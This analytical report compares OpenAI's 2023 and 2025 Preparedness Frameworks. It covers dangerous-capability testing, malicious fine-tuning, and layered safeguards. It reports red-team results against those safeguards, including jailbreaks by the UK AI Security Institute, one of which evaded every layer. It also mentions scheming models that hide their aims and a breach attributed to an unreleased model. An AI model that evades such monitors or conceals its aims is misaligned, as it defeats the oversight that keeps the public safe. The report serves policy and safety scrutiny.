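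The new threshold is probably much higher. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them and also did well at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI still placed it below High for self-improvement. A model with those results could very likely have written the pull request in the 2023 example.

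The new threshold isn't necessarily too high. ailabwatch considered it reasonable, because models below it "aren't scary in this category". But Mowshowitz found the prospect of a strong assistant for every researcher alarming, and thought it would be more natural to measure how much faster research goes, such as 50% or 100%.

He also asked why OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for this danger. He thought that if it had used 2021, as it did for biology, its models would already have been very close to High in April 2025. A fixed baseline still has an advantage, because the help from successive models adds up instead of becoming part of the baseline. But any boost that researchers were already getting from AI in 2024 doesn't count.

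#### How much higher is Critical?

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. Four weeks is one fifth of 20 weeks, so OpenAI was assuming that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must also last for "several months". If that means three months, or 13 weeks, OpenAI would go through about three generations before the model met the clause:

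- 13 weeks ÷ 4 weeks per generation ≈ 3 generations
- 3 generations × 20 weeks = 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace

OpenAI could therefore make more than a year's worth of progress in three months before this clause applied. Mowshowitz did the same calculation but thought four generations of models more likely, since each new model would speed up work on the next. He argued that by then it would be far too late to respond.

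OpenAI calls the speed clause a "lagging indicator" and presumably expects a model to meet the other clause first. That clause requires a "superhuman" research agent, but OpenAI doesn't say what the agent must be better at, or better than whom. The speed clause does cover a case that the old research clause missed. A model that made human researchers five times faster without replacing them would be Critical, even though it wouldn't be doing research "fully autonomously".

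A model can easily meet the old research clause without meeting either of the new ones. Such a model might work without supervision about as well as a good human researcher, find a way to train models with half the compute, and confirm that the method works. OpenAI gave this as an example of a critical capability in 2023. But the model would not be superhuman, and its discovery would not make progress five times as fast. Even if training took up the entire 20 weeks, halving the compute would shorten a generation only to about 10 weeks. Shortening it to four would take a fivefold gain, or more than two such discoveries in a row.

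OpenAI would have to stop developing this imaginary model under the 2023 framework until safeguards brought the risk down to high, but could continue under the 2025 framework. The model might well count as High under the newer framework, but the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement at that level is better security.

OpenAI had some reason to replace the old example, which didn't specify how large a model the efficiency gain had to apply to. In its test of small-model training, the score is the share of the original training time that an agent saves on one chip, so 50% means a twofold gain. The best human solution scores 72%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. A model could match that without being close to the runaway self-improvement that OpenAI feared in 2023. OpenAI also notes that success on this test doesn't show that a model can run training at the largest scale.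 But OpenAI could have fixed the example by specifying a scale, and it went much further by raising the requirement to superhuman ability. Mowshowitz had already called each of the three old critical clauses a "five-alarm fire" in 2023.

### The removal of low and medium

The 2023 framework had two levels below high. "Low" meant that a danger was not yet a significant problem. "Medium" described real but limited help:

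- In cybersecurity, the model more than doubles an attacker's speed on important tasks.
- In biology, it makes it easier for existing experts to create a known threat.
- In autonomy, it carries out chains of actions and acquires resources, for example by renting a server or completing a paid online job.

OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because, according to its change log, they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is nearly accurate for the 2023 rules. Those rules limited releases to models rated "medium" or below, which meant any model rated below "high". No rule about release, development or security treated a low model differently from a medium one.

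But OpenAI also meant the levels to give early warning, writing in 2023 that "monitoring gradations of risk will enable us to get in front of escalating threats". It also wrote that its procedural commitments applied whenever the risk in any category increased, which seems to include a move from low to medium. The framework required OpenAI to keep the Scorecard up to date but not to publish it. OpenAI still published ratings for models such as o3-mini and deep research, so outsiders could see what level each model had reached.

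Mowshowitz accepted much of OpenAI's reasoning for dropping the low and medium levels. Every model is at least low, everyone agreed that medium models were safe to release, and by 2025 any decent model was medium. He still regretted the change because the four levels had given people a common scale for comparing models. In 2023 he had used it to estimate GPT-4 Turbo at 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, where 1 was low and 4 was critical.

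Those decimals also point to a weakness of the old levels. Mowshowitz was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that had only just reached medium, but not one that had narrowly missed high, and OpenAI would have rated both medium. A medium rating therefore gave little warning once most models had one. It was most useful for spotting the first move up from low. In cybersecurity, it also covered the case that worried Stein-Perlman, a model that greatly speeds up human attackers without replacing them.

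The verdict is "loosened", though only slightly. OpenAI no longer has to rate models that fall below High, but it still publishes test results, which can be more informative than a level. Its card for Astra includes a test of predicting how well altered viruses assemble, on which a score of 0.6 would indicate a possible Critical capability. Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529, so Astra was fairly close to the threshold but no closer than the earlier model. But OpenAI often changes its tests. In the same card, it retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and introduced three new ones, so readers can't continue tracking trends on the retired tests.

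## When must a model be tested, and how thoroughly?

A danger threshold has no effect until OpenAI tests a model against it. In 2025, OpenAI weakened its duties to test models during training, to train them further on dangerous tasks (fine-tuning) and to forecast when they would become dangerous. It made other duties stricter, mainly those that apply when it changes how people can use an existing model.

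| Duty | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | At every more than twofold rise in effective compute, among other times | At one checkpoint, if OpenAI's forecasts justify it | Loosened |
| Tests before release | Part of continual testing | Automated tests for every covered model | Essentially unchanged |
| Agents used only inside OpenAI | Not singled out | Covered if they substantially advance the frontier | New |
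| Wider access to an existing model | Not mentioned | Covered if earlier reports no longer apply | New |
| Models derived from one below High | No exemption | Ordinarily exempt | Loosened |
| Fine-tuning for the misuse in question | Always | Depends on the access users will have | Loosened |
| Settings and tools | Tailored prompts where appropriate | Highest settings and best available tools | Tightened |
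| Expert and laboratory studies | Not a separate duty | At the SAG's discretion | New, but optional |
| Forecasting | A standing duty | None | Loosened |

### Testing during training

In 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models "continually", meaning before, during and after training, and often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, using five times as much computing power with algorithms that are twice as efficient raises effective compute tenfold.

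Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must test every covered model before deploying it. It will also choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) for testing during development, but only "if justified by our forecasts and threat models". The framework's introduction mentions tests during development without this condition, but the condition probably applies because it appears in the section that sets the scope of testing.

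Suppose OpenAI trains a new model from scratch with ten times the effective compute of the last model it tested, and that effective compute builds up evenly over the run. The two schedules would look like this:

| Point in the run | Effective compute, compared with the last model | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1× (the last model itself) | Test | No test |
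| 20% complete | 2× | Test | No test |
| 40% complete | 4× | Test | No test |
| 80% complete | 8× | Test | No test |
| Finished, before release | 10× | Test | Test |

The run passes three doublings and ends before the fourth, at 16 times. The 2023 framework therefore requires at least five rounds of tests. The 2025 framework requires one, or two if OpenAI's forecasts justify a checkpoint. If OpenAI never deploys the model, even internally, and sees no reason for a checkpoint, it doesn't have to test the model.

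In 2025, OpenAI dropped both the compute trigger for testing and the 2023 requirement to test a model after any non-trivial change in capability. It had a reasonable case for relying less on compute. Advances in reasoning, it explained, could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so a model might become much more dangerous well before its effective compute doubled. But the requirement to test after a change in capability already covered that case.

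METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had recommended the opposite three months earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier testing and better forecasting instead of more tests just before release, because a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 fits this concern, since OpenAI had not released the model responsible. More frequent tests might have given OpenAI more time to strengthen its defences, although they would not have contained the model.

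*We need 3rd party training run assessments* gives another reason to look at checkpoints. It argues that testing only the final model won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, and that assessors should also look at how the model developed during training.

OpenAI's later policies partly return to testing during training. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, and still sets only one fixed point for automated tests, before deployment. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the policy also requires OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models under EU rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and proposes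 requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

### Which models are covered?

The 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. OpenAI gives four examples:

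- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI uses
- any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
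- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) whose capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount

The explicit coverage of internal agents is an improvement, but a limited one, because OpenAI already had to test such agents during training. In 2023, OpenAI defined deployment as release for "external impact", so starting to use an agent internally did not by itself trigger any requirement. The rule about changes in access fills a gap. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have tested a model, offered it through its own servers and published the weights a year later without testing it again, because neither the model's compute nor its capability would have changed.

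The exemption for derived models makes the framework weaker. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing its numbers less precisely) from one below High will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable, but fine-tuning can teach a model new skills. OpenAI might also need to run the tests to discover an unexpected increase. The footnote is attached to the list of what OpenAI must test, so "safety measures" probably includes tests as well as safeguards.

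Before testing a model, OpenAI also has to judge whether the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles ambiguous cases.

OpenAI also doesn't define "frontier model". The newsletter Obsolete reported that in the week OpenAI published the 2025 framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and explained that the model was "not a frontier model". The missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped the tests. But Miranda Bogen complained to Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful new models. The term was no clearer in 2023. In a summary of its plans, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to evaluate "all our frontier models".

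### Automated tests and deep dives

Every covered model must undergo automated tests before deployment, but deep dives take place only if the SAG wants more evidence, even when the automated results suggest that a model is close to Critical. OpenAI mentions "periodic" deep dives to check the automated tests but doesn't say how often.

If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it isn't High and recommend no further action. An automated test that misses a danger could therefore end the investigation before the deep dive that might have exposed the mistake. OpenAI says it wants tests with "high recall", meaning they miss few dangerous models, but it doesn't set a minimum level of recall.

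OpenAI has never had a duty to run studies with human participants. Only the non-binding sample Scorecard of 2023 described such studies, in which biologists and students tried to write instructions for producing a biological agent, with and without GPT. OpenAI stopped repeating its capability tests on models with safeguards in place and now checks each safeguard separately.

OpenAI justified automation by pointing out that it was releasing models more often. Critics worried that it was also spending less time on each one. Days before the new framework appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions weren't very fair. Neither framework sets a minimum testing period, so a few days of testing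 could satisfy either one if it met the other requirements.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, so that poor prompting or a refusal doesn't hide a dangerous skill. For the 2023 framework's pre-mitigation score, OpenAI had to test both base models, with strong prompts where appropriate, and fine-tuned copies. To test for biological risk, for example, OpenAI might first train a copy on laboratory protocols.

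The 2025 framework specifies testing a model at its highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that helps a model use tools and complete long tasks), and in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The testing effort should also match "the level of expected access". For example, OpenAI would fine-tune a model if it planned to release the weights. Fine-tuning helps show what someone could teach the model, as well as what it can already do when it doesn't refuse.

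The case for the narrower rule is that most attackers can reach a model only through OpenAI's servers and can't retrain it however they like. Fine-tuning is also a lot of work. In the example of the tenfold run, testers would need 20 fine-tuned versions, one for each of the four 2023 categories at each of five rounds.

But a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them too. The 2023 security rule allowed for this because it depended on a score that took fine-tuning into account. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would not have to protect a model to the High standard if it tested below High without fine-tuning, even if a thief could bring it up to High with a little training. OpenAI does promise to treat any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which might lead it to be cautious about such a model, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a safety margin it would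 use.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the 2023 commitment before OpenAI weakened it. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, which he considered the strongest approach, but that he couldn't tell from public reports whether it was doing so. A commenter whose team had been working on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. According to the commenter, everyone had agreed that the tests would eventually include it.

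After the revision, Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, although he was happy overall to see the framework updated. His criticism is mostly right, though OpenAI kept the requirement in some form for models whose weights it releases. He is also right that the change log omits the reduction. Its item on elicitation refers to "more detail" and a range of techniques, but not to the narrower duty to fine-tune. Mowshowitz likewise warned readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. Neither Goldman and Kahn nor Obsolete reported a reply from OpenAI to Adler's point.

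### The narrower duty in practice: gpt-oss

OpenAI did carry out this kind of fine-tuning before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study* (2025), which relayed OpenAI's announcement, the model still didn't reach the High capability threshold.

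METR (2025) reviewed the method, but not the model's overall capabilities or the decision to release it. OpenAI first tried the method on another model, o4-mini, and showed the results to METR and other outside reviewers. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, and METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth.

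Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's ProtocolQA result might decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune on data more like the test, and OpenAI responded by adding protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. OpenAI also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and retested all the models.

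METR also asked for data on refusals, and OpenAI published results for a version it had trained only to stop refusing. The 2025 framework requires testing a similar version when OpenAI keeps a model's weights private. Readers can compare these results with those of the fully fine-tuned version to see how much the ordinary procedure might miss.

The experiments left out AI self-improvement, although OpenAI's example of when to fine-tune doesn't exclude any Tracked Category. They also assumed an attacker with limited resources, so they didn't cover cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively and publishing the result for others to build on.

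METR's sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed before the tests, but it didn't share them. Outsiders could therefore assess how OpenAI had fine-tuned the model but not how close the model had come to High. OpenAI later published passing scores for some of Astra's biology tests. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over its post. METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but said its conclusions had not changed.

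### The lost duty to forecast

In 2023, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for forecasting changes in danger levels and warning of them early. It also promised to keep researching how dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger. Safeguards such as stronger security take time to build, so OpenAI wanted to start before a model needed them.

In the 2023 framework's second example scenario, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models and calculates that a model in training will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months. The team asks the SAG for an urgent review, and OpenAI has to stop training the model on the basis of the forecast alone, until it has safeguards that will keep the risk at high or below.

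The 2025 framework no longer requires anyone to make forecasts, a change that none of the change log's twelve items mentions. Some of its rules still depend on them. For example, OpenAI says that it will treat models "forecasted to reach" Critical with extreme caution. It is also obliged to test a model partway through training only if there is a forecast, and without those tests it has less evidence for making one. If OpenAI discovered a better prompting method now, the framework would commit it only to "reassess our evaluations as needed".

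OpenAI still commits to starting work on safeguards before it makes a formal decision if a covered system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which gives it some lead time. But this duty applies only once OpenAI has recognized the danger, whereas the 2023 framework assigned a team to look for it.

OpenAI has continued to forecast, although the 2025 framework does not require it to. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach High in biology and that the company was increasing its safety testing in anticipation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, more than three weeks before it confirmed that rating.

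## What must be in place before a High model is released?

In 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below on its danger tests with safeguards in place. In 2025, OpenAI replaced that requirement with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must support that judgement in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI now has to gather better evidence about its safeguards, but the framework no longer specifies how effective they must be.

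| Part of the obligation | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for release | Post-mitigation score of medium or below | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Vaguer |
| Evidence | The same danger tests, repeated on the safeguarded model | How well each safeguard works, the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence | Tightened |
| Models only forecast to be high | Release must wait for safeguards | Work on safeguards must start | Loosened |
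| Safeguards that fail after release | OpenAI "will not continue with deployment" while the score is above medium | OpenAI reviews whether the safeguards still suffice | New duty to review; loosened on withdrawal |
| High self-improvement | Release must wait for safeguards | Only security controls in the table, but safeguards in the general text | Vaguer, and probably loosened |

### The 2023 rule: repeat the tests with safeguards on

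The 2023 rule set a definite end point by requiring safeguards to reduce the model's risk to "medium" or below. In biology, for example, OpenAI had to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities on the model with its safeguards in place and show that someone who had taken only an introductory biology course could no longer make a weapon with its help.

Repeating the tests is a poor way to show that safeguards work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 60% of the questions on a weapons test correctly. OpenAI trains it to refuse such questions, and its score drops to 2%. An attacker then finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety training, and the score returns to 60%. The 2% score measures only how the model responds to people who don't try to get around its refusals.

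Zach Stein-Perlman called the old method "totally inadequate" for this reason in his ailabwatch review, and OpenAI itself called it "flawed" in the 2025 change log. Both criticisms are slightly unfair to the 2023 text, in which OpenAI promised to look for the "worst known case" in safeguarded models as well. Its testers could have read that as an instruction to use the best jailbreaks they knew.

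The method also measured only the model, so even with better prompts it would have missed safeguards that work outside the model. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that restricting a release to trusted parties might be enough to reduce the risk. But neither that restriction nor banning users could have improved the model's score, because a model gives the same answers whoever is allowed to use it.

### The 2025 rule: make a case for the safeguards

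The 2025 procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI identifies the plausible ways in which this particular release could lead to severe harm.
2. For each of them, it chooses safeguards that would address the risk.
3. For each safeguard, it chooses a way of measuring how well it works and an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark.
4. It puts all of this into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information.
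5. The SAG compares the report with the model's capabilities and recommends release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient.

For misuse, OpenAI suggests three kinds of claim. *Robustness* means users can't get dangerous help from the model. *Usage monitoring* means OpenAI will catch misusers before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. *Trust-based access* means the people who have access won't misuse the model. OpenAI has to cover every plausible known path to severe harm, but one claim can be enough for each path.

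The table below applies this to an imaginary model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The measures resemble ones OpenAI lists as possibilities, but the pass marks are invented.

| Path to harm | Claim | Safeguard | Measure and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice finds a jailbreak | Robustness | Training to refuse, plus a filter on answers | Experts need at least 200 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most questions |
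| A novice collects harmless-looking pieces over several weeks | Usage monitoring | Automated monitors and human reviewers | Reviewers ban 95% of simulated attackers within two days |
| Someone poses as a scientist to obtain a less restricted version | Trust-based access | Checks on identity and on the laboratory | None of 50 fake applications succeeds |

If the experts needed 250 hours, OpenAI would record that the first safeguard had passed. It would also have to describe the remaining risk, such as someone finding and sharing a jailbreak after release, and the limits of the evidence, such as testing only in English.

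Not every release needs a new case. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so it expects most releases to need few new ones and little extra testing.

### Is the new standard stricter?

OpenAI has to do more work under the 2025 rule. It can't rely on a low score on one set of tests, and must assess how well each safeguard holds up and record what could still go wrong. It can also count bans and identity checks as safeguards, but only after measuring their effect. Stein-Perlman considers the three kinds of claim valid ways to prevent misuse. His one reservation is about using the number of jailbreaks found in *past* releases as evidence, because that number is little help in judging the risk from a skilled team that repeatedly jailbreaks the new model.

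The problem is that OpenAI chooses the pass marks and the framework sets no minimum. If OpenAI lowered the 200 hours in the example to 20, it would still be following the procedure. Stein-Perlman called the standard for High models "super vague" because "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would be the right goal at *any* level of danger, so it doesn't specify what this level requires. OpenAI could have set a specific level of assurance, such as a chance of less than one in a thousand per year that someone causes severe harm with the model's help. The long lists of safeguards in the appendix don't make up for this, since they are illustrative.

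The 2023 rule described the capability that could remain once the safeguards were on, and it didn't need a number to do so. OpenAI could have kept that description while replacing the re-test with better evidence. A numerical limit might have been false precision, because nobody can estimate the chance of a biological attack that well.

OpenAI therefore kept its promise of "stronger requirements" for the evidence it must collect, but not for the level of safety the evidence must establish.

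### The first models treated as High in biology

The 2023 rule never blocked a release, because OpenAI rated no model high before it rewrote the framework. OpenAI also did not classify o3 and o4-mini, its first models under the new version, as High. The first it did classify as High was ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI released it on 17 July 2025.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

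The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised this decision in its *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* questioned the timing, noting that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and that OpenAI had never explained why it rated that model below High. If o3 should have been rated High, OpenAI applied the rule three months late.

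#### The case for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, so readers can compare the case OpenAI actually made with the procedure. The report began with a detailed account, developed with outside biologists, of how an attacker might obtain and use a known virus. The account covered help for novices, as the High threshold requires, and went beyond the threshold by also covering help for experts. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and much of its case depends on that conclusion.

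It then added three layers of protection:

- It trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help with biology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.
- A fast classifier checked all traffic for biology. A second, reasoning model examined whatever the classifier flagged and could block an answer.
- Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users trying to create a biological threat, whom OpenAI could ban or, in extreme cases, report to the police.

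OpenAI's claims differ slightly from the framework's. It argued for robustness and for enforcement, which is close to the framework's usage monitoring. Its third claim, "access control", concerned preventing theft of a version of the model without refusals. OpenAI was still building a trusted-access programme for vetted scientists, and listed that programme as a remaining risk.

On difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs, the model's training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. The classifier caught 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard set. A rough calculation shows what these figures mean together, if one assumes that the layers fail independently:

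- The model gives an unsafe answer: 100% − 87.9% = 12.1%
- The two monitors miss it: 100% − (96.0% × 83.8%) ≈ 19.6%
- The answer reaches the user: 12.1% × 19.6% ≈ 2.4%

An attacker who tried 50 such prompts would then have about a 70% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI filled the hard set with examples that an earlier monitor had missed. It could also be higher, because a prompt that fools the model may also fool the monitors. One unsafe answer isn't nearly enough to build a weapon, but the estimate shows why the case can't rest on filters alone, and why OpenAI also has to ban persistent users before they collect enough answers.

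There is some evidence that OpenAI's enforcement system can catch attackers. OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through the system, which flagged every active tester, and staff banned them all. AI Lab Watch still expected attackers to get around bans by using several accounts, and considered the assumption that nobody could *keep* jailbreaking the system the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI said it had measures against banned users who return. The framework suggests testing such measures, but OpenAI didn't publish a test of them.

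The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. OpenAI patched them all but still had to send the patched system back for further testing. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure, but it thought the agent was more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

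OpenAI also gave non-biologists hour-long quizzes on making two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. For one biological agent, average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it doesn't rule out a moderate one. OpenAI still cited the results as evidence that users couldn't gain much by collecting small pieces of information across many sessions. A one-hour quiz is weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI's own account of the threat involves weeks of work.

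OpenAI's published case mostly omits the third step, the pass marks. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content, but it gave no minimum for the reasoning model or for the model's training, and it scored testers' successes against internal thresholds. The card reports that the reasoning model caught 83.8%, but not whether a lower rate, such as 75%, would have been enough. The full Safeguards Report may contain the missing pass marks.

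AI Lab Watch judged the protections "moderately robust". It considered OpenAI's overall work about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's. It also observed that this was the first time OpenAI had called a system safe because of its safeguards rather than its limited abilities.

#### GPT-5 and a known jailbreak

Three weeks later, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system, as High for the same precautionary reason. This was its first High model in the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. OpenAI may not know whether a suspicious API request comes from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. It introduced a field for identifying individual users and reserved the right to cut off developers who refused to use it after repeated harmful requests.

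According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company reused the agent's monitors without testing them again, as the framework allows. It did run new tests on the rest of the system. In about 380 hours, 19 testers with biology PhDs reported 46 potential jailbreaks through the API. Only three contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked those. In a separate exercise, attackers succeeded in 277 of 28,367 attempts, just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successes and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

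The UK AI Security Institute again did better. One of its jailbreaks evaded every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the system card. The institute had information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers don't have. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the same attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned.

This is compatible with the 2025 rule, because the SAG judges how much risk remains, not whether a jailbreak exists. The old re-test, which OpenAI discarded as flawed, might have been stricter if applied rigorously. OpenAI would have repeated its danger tests using the worst case it knew of, and this jailbreak would presumably have revealed most of what the model could do. If those capabilities were high, the release would have had to wait for the patch. OpenAI didn't have firm evidence that they were, so it's unclear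 whether the old rule would have delayed the release.

The 2025 text also requires little of OpenAI when jailbreaks appear after release. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that a safeguard isn't working, it must check the information and review whether its protections are sufficient, but the clause doesn't require it to withdraw the model in the meantime. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI went further and set up a team to patch newly discovered jailbreaks and a programme that pays researchers to find them.

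### The gap for self-improvement

The 2023 release rule covered all four categories, so a model that scored High for autonomy needed safeguards before release, just as one that scored High for biology did. OpenAI's sample Scorecard included a model that could complete freelance jobs with some assistance but completed none once the safeguards were on.

A table in OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the requirements for each category. Models with High capability in biology or cybersecurity need security controls, and they also need safeguards against misuse before external release. For models with High capability in self-improvement, the table lists only security controls. Yet the framework's general text requires every High model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize "the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment.

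One way to reconcile the general rule with the table is to treat the table as a minimum. OpenAI would then have to write a full safeguards case for a High self-improvement model, even though the table doesn't mention one. This reading fits both the word "must" in the general rule and OpenAI's description of the table's entries as "guidelines".

The other reading is that the general rule requires only security controls here. The table's column for associated risk supports this reading. OpenAI describes terror attacks for biology and a flood of cyberattacks for cybersecurity. For High self-improvement, it says only that AI research may be starting to accelerate and that OpenAI should by then have made progress on its safety and security investments. That is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't describe harm to anyone. If a model at this level has no associated risk of severe harm, the safeguards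 have nothing to minimize. Stein-Perlman's summary of the framework follows this reading and lists security controls as the only consequence.

The narrower reading seems closer to what OpenAI intended, because if it had wanted to require safeguards for release, it would probably have put them in the table, as it did twice on the same pages. That reading would make the 2025 rule clearly weaker than the 2023 one. Most of the risk from a model that speeds up AI research comes from its use inside OpenAI, which holding back its release wouldn't prevent. But a public release would also give the same boost to other developers, including careless ones, and the 2023 rule would have made OpenAI address that risk before releasing the model.

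OpenAI could leave the question open for more than a year. None of the three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, was High for self-improvement, and neither was GPT-6 Astra in September. By November, OpenAI was doing more than the narrow reading requires. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the GPT-6.2 card, which include threat modelling for self-improvement among the safeguards. Threat modelling is the first step of a safeguards case, although OpenAI had not changed the table to require one.

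## What must protect a High model inside OpenAI?

Safeguards on a release don't help if someone steals the model, or if the model itself starts causing harm while OpenAI's staff are using it. The 2023 framework has a rule about theft but only one sentence about models that cause harm by themselves. In 2025, OpenAI made its rule on theft more specific and wrote its first real rules on harm caused by the model itself. One of those new rules led to an accusation in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken Californian law.

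| Duty | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for security | By the time a model reaches high, with a forecast enough to start the duty | "As they are developed" | Vaguer |
| Security practices | A list of what hardening "might require" | A list that OpenAI "will require" | Tightened |
| Who checks security | OpenAI's Security team | Outside auditors, "regularly" | Tightened |
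| Attackers to withstand | "Relevant actors" | "External and internal adversaries" | Tightened on insiders; otherwise unchanged |
| Misalignment at High, cybersecurity | None | Safeguards for large-scale internal use | New, and stricter |
| Misalignment at High, other categories | None | A report if the model also has long-range autonomy | New, but only a "potential response" |

### From "might require" to "will require"

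In 2023, OpenAI promised to harden its security so that nobody could get around its safeguards by stealing the model. A thief with the weights can run a model on other computers, where OpenAI's filters and bans don't apply. OpenAI committed firmly to this goal ("we will ensure") but not to specific measures. It wrote that hardening "might require" limiting access to a short list of named people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving security work a higher priority. The Security team both chose the controls and assessed them.

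The words "we will require" bind OpenAI more in the 2025 framework because they apply to particular practices. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication on managed devices and may have only the access their jobs require (least privilege). On-call staff must monitor security logs around the clock, outside auditors must check the controls, and OpenAI must publish summaries of the findings. Letting employees reach a High model's weights with only a password would break the 2025 rules. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could have defended this by saying its Security team thought a password was enough.

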